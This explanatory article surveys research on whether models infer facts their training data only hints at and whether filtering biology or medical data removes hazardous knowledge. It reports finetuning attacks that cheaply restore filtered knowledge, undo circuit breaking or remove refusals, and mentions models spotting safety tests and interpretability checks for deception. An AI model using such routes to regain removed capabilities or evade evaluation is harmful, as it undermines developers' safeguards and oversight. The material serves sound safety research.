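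Supporters of testing acknowledge that a wrong answer doesn't prove the model can't produce the right one, since another prompt might have worked. If one prompt in a million gets the model to reveal something, 10,000 random prompts have only about a 1 percent chance of including such a prompt. Testers don't choose prompts at random, but they find only what they think to ask about. Models also distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to. O'Brien and colleagues likewise say that the attacks they tried on their own filtered models give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

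Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is partly an attempt to get around the difficulty of controlling what models learn. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in a 2025 essay that reliably keeping models from knowing or revealing dangerous things is very difficult, and that people can currently find jailbreaks only by trying them. If researchers could look inside a model, they might be able to block jailbreaks systematically and describe what dangerous knowledge the model has. In the long term, Amodei hopes for something like a "brain scan" that has a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power.

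In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda doubts that current lines of research, including interpretability, will produce highly reliable ways to check the safety of superintelligent systems, but still considers interpretability worth pursuing as one of several imperfect tools. In December 2025, Nanda described in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* how a team at Google DeepMind had moved from trying to understand models completely to doing work it could check on concrete tasks.

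Even a perfect examination would reveal a problem only after the developer had paid for the training run, and methods for removing knowledge at that stage tend to be easy to undo. The safest response might be to filter the data and train again. Examination and filtering can therefore work together, because examination can show that a model has a problem and filtering is one of the few ways to fix it.

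### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to four questions that evidence could settle, at least in part.

1. How strong is inference from scattered evidence, and how does it change with scale? If large models can infer complicated facts from faint hints, the critics of filtering are right to worry. If the ability stays limited to simple regularities, filtering can protect detailed technical knowledge. *Connecting the Dots* left it open how far the ability extends to more complex facts. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn from the few samples that slip through.

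2. Does filtering leave enough evidence behind? If filtered models stay ignorant as they grow and remain expensive to retrain, that favours filtering. If they recover the knowledge, it matters how. Recovery from missed documents calls for a better classifier, while recovery from implicit evidence would support the critics' deeper objection.

3. Can anyone predict the effects of a dataset by reading it? If so, overseers can do much of their work before training, and filters can target what actually causes harm. If not, they have to examine the model. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, say that existing methods struggle to detect unintended biases before finetuning. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports accurate predictions for preference datasets, which record which of several answers people or models prefer. A method that works only on a whole dataset would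 still leave the critics right about checking documents one by one.

4. Can anyone search a finished model for knowledge they don't already suspect it has? If so, examining the model is the best safeguard, and a leaky filter matters less because the developer can find out what got through. If not, prevention matters more, and so does the quality of the filter. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives some grounds for hope, since finetuning on a narrow subject left visible traces inside models. But its researchers suspect that the traces come from overfitting, and mixing ordinary pretraining text into the finetuning data removed most of them.

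A model's strong ability to infer facts from scattered training documents would be less alarming if developers could search the model for what it had inferred. If the search fails, developers would have no dependable way to establish what such a model knows, and their only remaining safeguard would be to limit who can use it and for what.

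## Can models infer facts that their training data only hints at?

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a language model can infer a fact that none of its training documents states. It used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, but later researchers have reused the tasks. Readers have disagreed about what the results mean.

Each task starts with a hidden value z, taken from a set Z of possibilities, such as one city out of all the cities in the world. One function, φ_T, generates training documents from z, and another, φ_E, generates test questions:

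d₁, …, dₙ ~ φ_T(z) and Q ~ φ_E(z),

where "~" means "drawn at random from". To answer the questions, a model also needs knowledge from pretraining, such as what people eat in Paris. The five tasks vary in what z is and how much each document reveals about it.

| Task | Example of a hidden value | What one training document contains | Example of a test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | City 50337 is Paris | The distance from City 50337 to Sydney | Which country is City 50337 in? |
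| Coins | Coin A lands heads 70 percent of the time | The result of one flip | How likely is coin A to land heads? |
| Functions | f divides by 3 and rounds down | f(19) = 6 | What does f compute? |
| Mixture of Functions | The two functions x − 1 and 3x | Three inputs and outputs of one of them, without a name | Which functions are in use? |
| Parity Learning | X₁ = 1, X₂ = 0, X₃ = 0 | Whether X₁ + X₂ + X₃ is odd or even | What is X₂? |

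### Naming a city from distances

For the Locations task, the researchers chose Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, and labeled each with "City" and a random five-digit number. The training documents gave distances and compass directions between these places and known cities.

A few distances are enough to fix a location. Suppose a document states that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. The city must then lie on a circle around Sydney that passes through Paris and very nearly through London. The distance to Chicago distinguishes the two, because Paris is about 300 km further from Chicago than London is. Two circles usually cross at two points, so a third distance is needed to tell which is correct.

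To write this as an equation, let u be the arrow of length 1 that points from the centre of the Earth to the unknown city, and let vᵢ be the same kind of arrow for known city i. If the two cities are dᵢ apart along the surface and the Earth is a sphere of radius R, then

u · vᵢ = cos(dᵢ / R).

Each distance gives one linear equation for the three coordinates of u. Three known cities therefore determine u, as long as they don't all lie on one great circle (a circle that divides the globe in half).

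The researchers added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them with figures it had memorised in pretraining. They also used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, because short distances to Brussels and Amsterdam would have made Paris easy to guess. With this noise, three documents locate a city only roughly, but over thousands of documents the errors largely cancel. Training only made GPT-3.5 better at predicting distances, and one way to predict them well is to treat City 50337 as Paris. The model may not have done anything like solving equations for the city's location.

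The researchers finetuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, each for one pass through 25,225 documents, or 5,045 per unknown city. The models' predicted distances to faraway cities held out of training were off by 283 km on average. The models did worse on cities nearer than 2,000 km, probably because they had trouble giving distances shorter than any they had trained on. When asked which city a label stood for, they gave the right name 56 percent of the time. They could also pick the right city from others in the same country in multiple-choice questions.

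One set of questions was about local food, so the models had to link the label to a country and the country to a dish. When the wrong options came from neighbouring countries, the models gave the right food an average probability of 57 percent.

An error of 283 km is nearly the distance from Paris to London, so the models may have relied partly on how famous places are, as GPT-3.5 did when it mistook Ankara for Istanbul.

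### Coins, functions and parities

In the hardest of the coin questions, the model had to distinguish a coin that lands heads 80 percent of the time from one that lands heads 70 percent of the time, which takes at least 122 flips to do reliably. The models' answers were not very accurate, but models trained on the 80 percent coin consistently gave "80 percent" a higher probability than models trained on the other coin did. From these probabilities alone, the researchers could tell which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. Guessing would get at least 22 of 24 right about once in 56,000 attempts. So nearly every model had learned something about its coin's bias, even though asking one model a single question might well have produced a wrong answer.

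For the Functions task, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 19 simple functions, each labelled with six random letters, using whole-number inputs from −99 to 98. The models could define most of the functions in Python, but did poorly on some that both multiplied and added. They could also invert functions, computing x from f(x). This was surprising because a model finetuned on "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B, a failure called the "reversal curse". The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5 had already learned how to invert functions in pretraining and only had to identify the function.

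To check whether the model was just recognising functions that are common on the web, the researchers trained it on sums with large random constants, such as x + 883, and it still did well. It was much worse at combining two of the functions it had learned. It beat the baseline by 6 percent when applying one function to the output of another, and by 20 percent when adding or subtracting them, even though the finetuning data included worked combinations of eight other functions.

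In these tasks, all the evidence about a fact shares a label. The researchers designed Mixture of Functions to test what happens without one. For each training run, they picked two functions out of five. Each of the 6,000 documents showed three input-output pairs from one of the two, without naming it or hinting that there were two. The models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. They did poorly at identifying the two functions, but they beat the baseline both at this and at saying how many functions there were. This task is the most like ordinary text, where hints about a fact don't come with a shared label.

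In Parity Learning, GPT-3.5 assigned an average probability of 80 percent to the correct value of a hidden variable, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The researchers got similar results with Llama 3, a Meta model with public weights.

### Baselines and comparisons

As a baseline for answers about a function f₁, Treutlein and colleagues mostly counted how often the finetuned model gave f₁'s definition by mistake when asked about the other functions. This is stricter than asking the original model the same questions, which would be a poor baseline because that model often refuses to answer questions about a function it hasn't been trained on. A finetuned model that had learned the 19 definitions but not which label goes with which would give f₁'s definition about once in 19 attempts for any label, so it would score no better than the baseline.

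When the researchers put training documents in the prompt instead of finetuning on them, GPT-3.5 essentially failed at Locations, Coins and Parity Learning. It beat the baseline on the two function tasks but did worse than after finetuning. Using 200 examples rather than 10 helped little or not at all. But the researchers didn't let the model reason in writing, and they chose the tasks to showcase finetuning. A current model that could reason in writing would probably identify Paris fairly easily from the same list of distances.

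GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both models. On three of them, GPT-4 was no better at predicting held-out examples of the training task, so its advantage was in using what it had learned to answer new kinds of questions. This is some evidence that the ability grows with scale, but only OpenAI knew what else differed between the two models.

The researchers got nearly every task they tried to work, although they had to adjust the difficulty. They doubted that models could yet make dangerous inferences, partly because the tasks were simple.

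### New names for old concepts

Soon after the results came out, one reader in an online discussion argued that they weren't surprising. GPT-3.5 could already answer questions about the function x − 176, so it had to represent that function internally. At first, the label f activates this representation and all the others only to some tiny random degree. Each finetuning step then strengthens whichever connection improves the predictions, until f reliably activates x − 176. In this account, the ability to write the function down, invert it or talk about it comes entirely from pretraining. The reader doubted that "reasoning" was the right word for this.

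Another reader agreed with this account but found it more alarming. Once a model has learned a pattern that its data only implied, it can use that pattern to learn another in further training. After enough such steps, the model could end up with patterns far from anything in the data, and overseers wouldn't know what to test for. The experiments show only the first step, and the weak results on combining functions suggest that the second was hard for GPT-3.5.

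The researchers replied that these explanations might be partly right, but that models learned to predict their training data much more reliably than to answer questions about it. One of them then measured the correlation between how well each model predicted a function outside the range of its training inputs and how often it defined the function correctly. The correlation was only about 0.16. One model predicted 1.75x well within the training range, but when asked for a definition it gave answers such as 2x, 3.5x and 1.5x. So a model can learn to produce a function's values without firmly linking the function's label to the right concept.

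In 2025, *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* looked for the link inside Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with public weights. The researchers used a common way of finetuning called LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. For an input x to a given layer, the add-on adds a vector BAx to the layer's output, where A and B are the matrices it trains. This vector could in principle be different for every token. The researchers compared the vectors it added on 20 tokens from a training example and 20 tokens from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of them lay along the same line. The finetuning had therefore come close to replacing the layer's output h with

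h + cv,

where v is a fixed direction and c is a number that sets how strongly to push. Researchers call v a "steering vector", because adding it steers the model towards some concept or behaviour.

When the researchers removed the add-on and added only v, the model could still answer questions about a function it had learned, though less reliably. They also trained a steering vector directly. For the cities and functions, they added this vector only where the label appeared, and it worked at least as well as the full add-on. For a model finetuned to always choose the safe option, v favoured words such as "cautious" and "lowering", and words for reduction in Chinese, Japanese and other languages.

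These results fit the idea that finetuning connects a label to a concept the model already has, but the training doesn't seem to simply make "City 12345" stand for London. If it did, v should resemble the difference between the model's internal states for "London" and for the label. It had very little in common with that difference, and training runs with different random seeds found quite different vectors.

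Whether the model made the inference also depended on which parts of the network the training could change, even when the documents were the same. An add-on in a single layer worked for functions and, less well, for cities. With add-ons in every layer, the model could hardly answer the questions about either. The researchers think it probably overfitted, meaning that it learned details of the training examples at the expense of the general pattern.

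If this account is right, a model can infer only what it can already represent, but this includes combinations it has never seen, such as x + 883 or a giraffe playing chess in Antarctica. A model might therefore be able to infer a laboratory procedure made up of ordinary steps, though it would need separate evidence for each detail.

### Recognising a chatbot from its description

A model may also have to recognise its situation from a description in its training data. For example, the training data may describe a safety test, and a later prompt may resemble that test. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) studied a simple version of this in *Out-of-Context Abduction*. Abduction is inference to the best explanation, such as concluding from a wet lawn that it has rained.

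The researchers finetuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three fictional chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers only yes or no and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The descriptions included no examples of these behaviors. The researchers then showed the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies were, for example, in German, and asked for its name.

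After seeing one or more replies in German, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84 percent of the time. It did so 49 percent of the time without seeing any replies, so the replies account for only part of that figure. It didn't recognise the other two chatbots, and seeing Axolotl's replies made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. GPT-4o mini recognised none of the three.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o in seven stages on replies with more and more words that began with vowels. A model first trained on the descriptions began about half its words with vowels after four stages, while a model without that training took seven. The model trained on the descriptions also called itself Axolotl more often during the first five stages than before them. This later faded, possibly because further training overwrote what the model had learned from the descriptions. If the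 effect holds up, training on descriptions of a behaviour could help a model later learn that behaviour faster, even if the descriptions include no examples of it.

Imran and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may first connect the German text to the description "answers in German", then connect that description to the name. Alternatively, finetuning may have stored the name and the description so close together that German text activates both. Asking the model which chatbot would *not* have written the replies would help distinguish the two explanations, because an association alone isn't enough to answer that question.

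### Facts learned in separate documents

The model could answer the food questions about hidden cities partly because it already knew which dishes belong to which country. Combining two facts is harder when both are new. In the study by Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), models failed to combine invented facts from separate documents unless they wrote out their reasoning. They could combine such facts silently if the two had appeared together in training or were both in the prompt.

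In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch, which let them control all of the training data. They invented 100,000 people with birthdays, employers and other details, and gave each person a friend and an enemy. Their basic model answered 97 percent of direct questions correctly, such as when a person was born or who their friend was. On questions about when a person's friend was born, it got about 1 percent right, which is no better than chance.

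Then they added training text that combined such facts, but only for some of the people. With the best mixture, the model answered 76 percent of two-hop questions correctly for people in that text, including those who didn't appear again in finetuning. For everyone else, accuracy stayed at about 1 percent. The model seems to have learned associations for particular people rather than a general way of combining facts. If large models worked like this, a filter could leave both premises of a hazardous conclusion in the data, and the model still wouldn't combine them without writing out the steps, unless its training text had already combined facts about the same things.

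The order in which a model processes information may explain part of the difficulty. To find the birthday of Maria's friend in a single forward pass, the model has to identify the friend early enough for later layers to look up the birthday. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies in which models found the middle step correctly but their later layers often failed to use it. Written reasoning avoids this problem because the model writes down the friend's name and then starts a new pass with the name in its input.

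Larger models do a little better in controlled tests. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens answered direct questions about birth years with at least 99 percent accuracy. The researchers also tested what they call arguably the simplest two-hop question, which requires combining two facts. Only the 8-billion-parameter Transformers (the standard design for language models) reached about 50 percent accuracy, and most of the other models scored close to chance. The researchers expect that larger models with more data may do better.

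Models' success at combining real facts also varies widely with the type of fact. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* excluded questions where the starting point and the answer might have appeared together in training. The best models combined the facts 80 percent of the time when the middle step was a country, but only 5 percent of the time when it was a year.

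### What changed with newer models

The best models can now answer some questions that require working out a year first, like the one about Taylor Swift and the Nobel Prize. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* also tested three-hop questions. In one, the model has to add Michael Faraday's age at death to 1900, identify who won best actor for a film released that year, and give the winner's birth year. GPT-4 got 3.9 percent of the three-hop questions right. Gemini 3 Pro got 18 percent, or 34 percent when the prompt also contained filler numbers. Greenblatt couldn't fully switch off Gemini's written reasoning and says there is a small chance that some of it went undetected.

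Greenblatt also put tables with all the necessary facts in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow the links. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got every two-hop and three-hop question right, and over 75 percent of the four-hop ones. It was much worse at questions that relied on its memory. Retrieving facts from the weights at the right moment therefore seems to be harder than following a chain of links.

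In September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reported another large improvement. The author wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, without written reasoning. One prompt asked the model to find the inventor that Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. Astra always answered correctly, and Sol did so 30 percent of the time. When the question described Belgrade as the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube instead of naming it, Astra's accuracy fell to 70 percent and Sol's to zero. When the question also replaced the Danube's name with "the longest river through Einstein's birthplace", Astra's accuracy fell to 20 percent. The author roughly estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops, some of them through fairly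 obscure facts, and Sol two or three.

This test was informal, but the author made up many of the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised their answers. One possible explanation for the improvement is that Astra is a "looped" model, which runs information through the same layers more than once. A fact found late in one loop could then help the model look up another fact in the next loop. According to the post, OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to greater general intelligence.

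Broader tests support the same conclusion. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without letting them reason in writing ("no-CoT" means no chain of thought). It measured each model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model gets right half the time. Its median forecast was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's horizon is probably already 15 to 40 minutes, although Astra did so well on the tests that they no longer measure its ability precisely.

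So the failures of 2024 were not a permanent limit of language models. Karmim and colleagues argue that more parameters can't make up for missing exposure, and that may still be true of invented people who appear only in bare biographies. But famous people, places and elements appear together on the web in many combinations, which may give large models the exposure they need. Karmim and colleagues leave this possibility open.

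The questions given to Astra used facts that documents state outright, so they don't show how well it would infer a fact from thousands of faint hints.

### From finetuning to pretraining

The datasets in *Connecting the Dots* made the inference about as easy as possible. One document in five was about Paris, always under the same label, and the rest made the same kind of statement about four other cities. In a corpus of 410 million documents, the size that O'Brien and colleagues filtered, 5,045 documents would be about one in 81,000. The hints would use different names and formats, and the model would learn many other things between them.

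It also matters when the hints arrive. GPT-3.5 already had a detailed concept of Paris before it was finetuned on distances. During pretraining, a model may see the hints before it has any concept to link them to, and it would then have to form the concept too. But a pretraining corpus provides far more background knowledge than a finetuning set, and capable models may infer more from each hint.

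Karkada and colleagues recovered the order of the months by combining faint evidence from ordinary text, but the seasons affect a huge number of words. Learning a hazardous technical fact that affects a few hundred documents improves a model's predictions much less, and the finetuning experiments do not show that a model would infer such a fact during pretraining.

### Models with a historical cutoff

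A more realistic test is to train a model only on text written before a certain date, then ask it about later discoveries. The cutoff removes every statement of those discoveries but keeps the evidence the discoverers had.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on text from before 1931. The researchers measured how improbable the wording of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events was under the model. Improbability rose for events after the cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is little evidence that the model is poor at inference, since nobody could have predicted most of those events from the newspapers of 1930. The researchers also gave their pre-1931 models a few example programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and at least one model wrote a correct new program.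 It learned to do this from the examples in the prompt, not from hints in its training data.

Levine and colleagues call such models free of contamination by construction, but dates in archives are often wrong. 张 (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* based on a report in *Nature*, that the 1930 model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested several historical models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The models' knowledge generally stopped at their cutoffs, but the researchers caution that this can't rule out leaks. Even a correct answer about an earlier event may come from a later account of it. If a historical model came up with a later discovery, its developers would first have to rule out a misdated book, just as the developer of a filtered model would have to rule out a missed document.

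In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, proposed a test for general AI: train a model on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The test is a much harder version of the one in *Connecting the Dots*, because the model would have to infer a theory of gravity instead of the identity of a city. Some of the hints were in print by 1911. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows, mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and Einstein had already argued that gravity and acceleration have the same effects inside a closed box.

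Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that a language model could not get to general relativity from the observations that pointed to it, because induction needs plenty of data and those observations were few. Zahavy thinks a model could derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but is structurally incapable of coming up with them. Coming up with them takes a more demanding kind of abduction than GPT-4o needed to recognise Pangolin, where the right explanation was one of three it had read about.

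The early attempts that 张 describes mostly failed. An independent researcher trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and prompted it with observations that later led to quantum theory and relativity. When prompted with the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses. That is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta, but the model didn't develop it and mostly imitated the language of old physics texts. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues trained a model on simulated planets that obeyed Newton's laws. It learned something about their orbits, but it came up with a different, wrong law of gravity for each planetary system instead of a single law for all of them.

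These models were far weaker than the best current ones. In May 2026 an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan considers the disproof a real conceptual advance, and AI has since gone much further in mathematics. But AI made these advances with access to the modern literature, so they don't settle Hassabis's question. The question is hard to test fairly because the surviving text from before 1911 is tiny compared with the trillions of tokens that current models train on, so a model that failed might simply be too weak. If a model succeeded by reasoning at length in writing, that would show that a capable model can rebuild a missing theory from the remaining text, but not that training alone had put the theory into its weights.

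## Does removing documents remove the knowledge?

Developers who filter training data for safety want a model that lacks one subject but knows everything else, unlike a model with a historical cutoff, which lacks everything after a certain year. Since 2025, several groups have trained models from scratch to test whether this works. Some filtered models score no better than chance on the unwanted subject, while others seem to have lost nothing. The groups mainly wanted to measure how much knowledge filtering removes, but what remains is also evidence about whether models rebuild missing knowledge.

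### A filtering pipeline, step by step

Several AI companies have said that they filter pretraining data for harmful content, but as of mid-2025 none had explained precisely what they removed or how. O'Brien and colleagues published their whole method in *Deep Ignorance*. It works like this:

1. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, reads 24,453 example documents on the unwanted subject and lists their technical terms.
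2. A plain text search sends every document with at least two of these terms, about 8 percent of the corpus, to a classifier.
3. The classifier picks out the documents to delete. It is a small language model called ModernBERT that the researchers finetuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, including examples of the unwanted subject, ordinary biology and general text.
4. The researchers train a new model from scratch on what is left. They repeat a little of it, so that filtered and unfiltered models see the same number of tokens.

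Filtering this way takes little computing. The whole run took about a day and a half on 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the classifier used less than 1 percent as much computing as training the model. The text search keeps the amount of computing low, but it misses documents that hint at a fact in everyday words, so they never reach the classifier.

The researchers trained one model with 6.9 billion parameters on unfiltered data and others on filtered data. Their strictest filter used the term search alone. A weaker filter used the term search for most of training, but used the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens, which contained more specialised text.

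### Near chance, until the answer is in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, the biology questions from WMDP. Each question has four options, so guessing gets 25 percent right on average, but always picking the longest option gets 46 percent. So the researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that doesn't show the model the options together. For each question, they calculated how probable each answer was under the model and counted the most probable one as its choice.

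On the harder version, the filtered models scored at chance. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model but kept more knowledge than a model trained with "circuit breaking", a kind of finetuning that scrambles a model's internal states when it processes text on the unwanted subject.

The researchers then attacked the models by finetuning them on the 24,453 example documents for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. In forum posts about the work, O'Brien (2026) writes that the filtered models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered one. However, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, describe this finetuning as enough to recover the lost performance. They estimate that such an attack costs about $50 in computing if the attacker already has the text.

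Finetuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back in the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. So circuit breaking seems to hide knowledge that is still in the weights, while the filtered models had little knowledge to recover.

Filtering stopped helping once the answer was in the prompt. The researchers had a language model write a question about each of 1,000 biology abstracts that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models did well. Models that had also gone through circuit breaking still did poorly, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both finetuned the model and supplied the abstract. The filter had removed facts about biology but not the ability to reason about them. A model would also need that ability to rebuild missing facts from what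 it still knows.

In 2025 the researchers played down this weakness because anyone who can find the right paper can read it without a model. O'Brien now considers that a mistake. AI agents now greatly help even people who already know how to do the work, so giving a capable model the missing papers could matter a lot. O'Brien worries that the original paper gave "a too rosy picture" of filtering and expects aggressive filtering to work only for a time as models improve.

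### A small effect and no visible effect

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six kinds of classifier but had no labelled documents to test them on, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write harmful documents by answering questions from WMDP and harmless ones by answering ordinary science questions.

The best classifier on these documents was Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself, which worked from written instructions and had an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of harmful documents that a classifier catches with the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and a perfect score is 1. A much smaller finetuned model scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers scanned everything with the small classifier and tried adding Sonnet as a second step.

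With the small classifier alone, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, while scores on harmless subjects showed no significant drop. Chance is 25 percent, so the filter removed about a third of the model's lead over guessing. With Sonnet as the second step, the filtered model did slightly better on the weapons questions than the unfiltered one. The researchers suspect this happened because real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. Every harmful document in their test was also a direct answer to an exam question, so a high F1 score doesn't show whether a classifier would notice a hint.

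OpenAI got a more discouraging result. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared the open-weight model gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general abilities. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biosecurity text out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half, but it hadn't made the same cuts for o4-mini. The researchers finetuned both models to stop refusing and expected o4-mini to do better at biology, but the two did about equally well. O'Brien has written that OpenAI's negative results are hard to reconcile with the positive ones, and he probably meant this comparison.

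Halving a dataset is different from removing a subject from it. If 100 documents state a fact and a developer drops half of them at random, about 50 statements remain. Even a fact stated in only ten documents would disappear in only about one in 1,000 cases. The two models also differed in other ways, and o4-mini may have had the same filter for hazardous text, since OpenAI had built that filter for the earlier GPT-4o. So the result suggests that thinning out biology data does little, but it isn't good evidence against filters that remove nearly all of it.

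### Filtering single tokens

Token filtering handles pages that only touch on the unwanted subject better than document filtering does. Rathi and Radford give the example of an article about growing vegetables in water that mentions food poisoning in passing. A document filter has to keep the medical words or discard the whole article.

The hard part is labelling the tokens, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security, depending on the words around it. The researchers first used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which a person can describe in words. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. This was too slow for a whole corpus, so they used the labels to train a small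 classifier. It combines a model that reads left to right with one that reads right to left, so it can use the words on both sides of a token.

They then tried two ways of filtering. In "loss masking", the medical tokens stay in the text, but the model isn't trained to predict them. "Removal" also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and both document and token filtering became more effective as the models grew. At the largest size, token removal made training about 7,000 times less efficient for medicine, while document filtering made it about 30 times less efficient. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When they had to answer health questions in their own words, they often wrote nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

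Token removal was also the hardest method to undo. An attacker finetuning the 1.8-billion-parameter model to match an unfiltered one on medical text needed 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, a leading unlearning method. The multiple was 3 for loss masking and 1.5 for document filtering.

Removal and loss masking give different results even though neither method trains the model to predict medical words. With loss masking, the model still sees those words while it learns to predict the ordinary words that follow, and this may teach it something about medicine. If so, this is a simple case of learning from implicit evidence. But a model that has never seen a medical term also has to learn the term itself during the attack, which could account for some of the difference.

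A simple classifier using the filtered models' internal states could still separate medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as one using an unfiltered model's, but it struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford think the models mostly separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. That distinction is enough to train a model to refuse. After the same refusal training, models trained with medical tokens removed refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model.

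### Proteins, where the labels are better

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as ordinary language models learn from text. The training algorithm hides some amino acids, and the model predicts them. Maiwald and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere, trained such models on a public database with and without viral proteins. The models had 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

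The database records which organism each protein comes from, so the filter doesn't rely on inferring this from the content and should miss very little. The broadest filter also removed proteins from other organisms that closely resemble viral ones. Removing these similar proteins is the closest any of these filters came to deliberately removing implicit evidence.

Filtering made the models worse at predicting amino acids in viral proteins, and the damage grew with each increase in model size. Performance on other proteins hardly changed. The researchers also compared the models' predictions of the effects of mutations with laboratory measurements. For viral proteins, the correlation between predictions and measurements rose by 0.196 from the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, but by only 0.071, or 36 percent as much, in models trained without any viral proteins.

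The filtered models had therefore learned something about viral proteins from non-viral ones. What they learned fits the distinction between regularities and details. The larger models lost less accuracy in predicting whether a mutation leaves a protein stable, which depends on chemistry that all proteins share, than in predicting how it affects the virus's fitness. When a filter removed only some families of viruses, they did worse mostly on those families and didn't make up for the missing data by learning from the families that remained.

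Broader filters did more damage, but with sharply diminishing returns. The narrowest filter removed 0.11 percent of the database and the broadest removed 4.8 percent, yet in models with 650 million parameters the broadest did only 1.6 times as much damage. This was partly because most of the damage came from removing a single family of viruses, which the narrowest filter had already removed.

Finetuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. The cost rose with model size, but even the largest model needed only 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip, or $47 to $79 of compute. The estimate leaves out the cost of finding the data, but most protein data is public. This weakens the case for filtering as a way to make misuse more expensive, at least for models this small.

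Permitted data restored some of the ability too. The researchers finetuned the largest filtered model only on measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, which closed 63 percent of its original gap on viral proteins and 33 percent on a separate set of tests. None of the new data was about viruses, so the improvement must have come from a general skill that carried over. The unfiltered model also gained from the same finetuning and stayed ahead.

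The AI company Scale, working with several universities and research groups, reports a similar problem with Evo 2, a model of DNA. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. Scale says harmful knowledge may remain in the model's hidden layers anyway, and that common techniques can recover it.

### Training against a subject

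Filtering only withholds text, but in *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi also used the removed documents to suppress medical knowledge during training. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered corpus, they took one step that adjusted the weights to make the most medical of the removed documents less probable.

The table shows how many tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to reach the unfiltered model's loss:

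| Method | 113 million parameters | About 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
| Token filtering | 160,000 tokens | 230,000 tokens |
| Document filtering with suppression | 390,000 tokens | 2,090,000 tokens |

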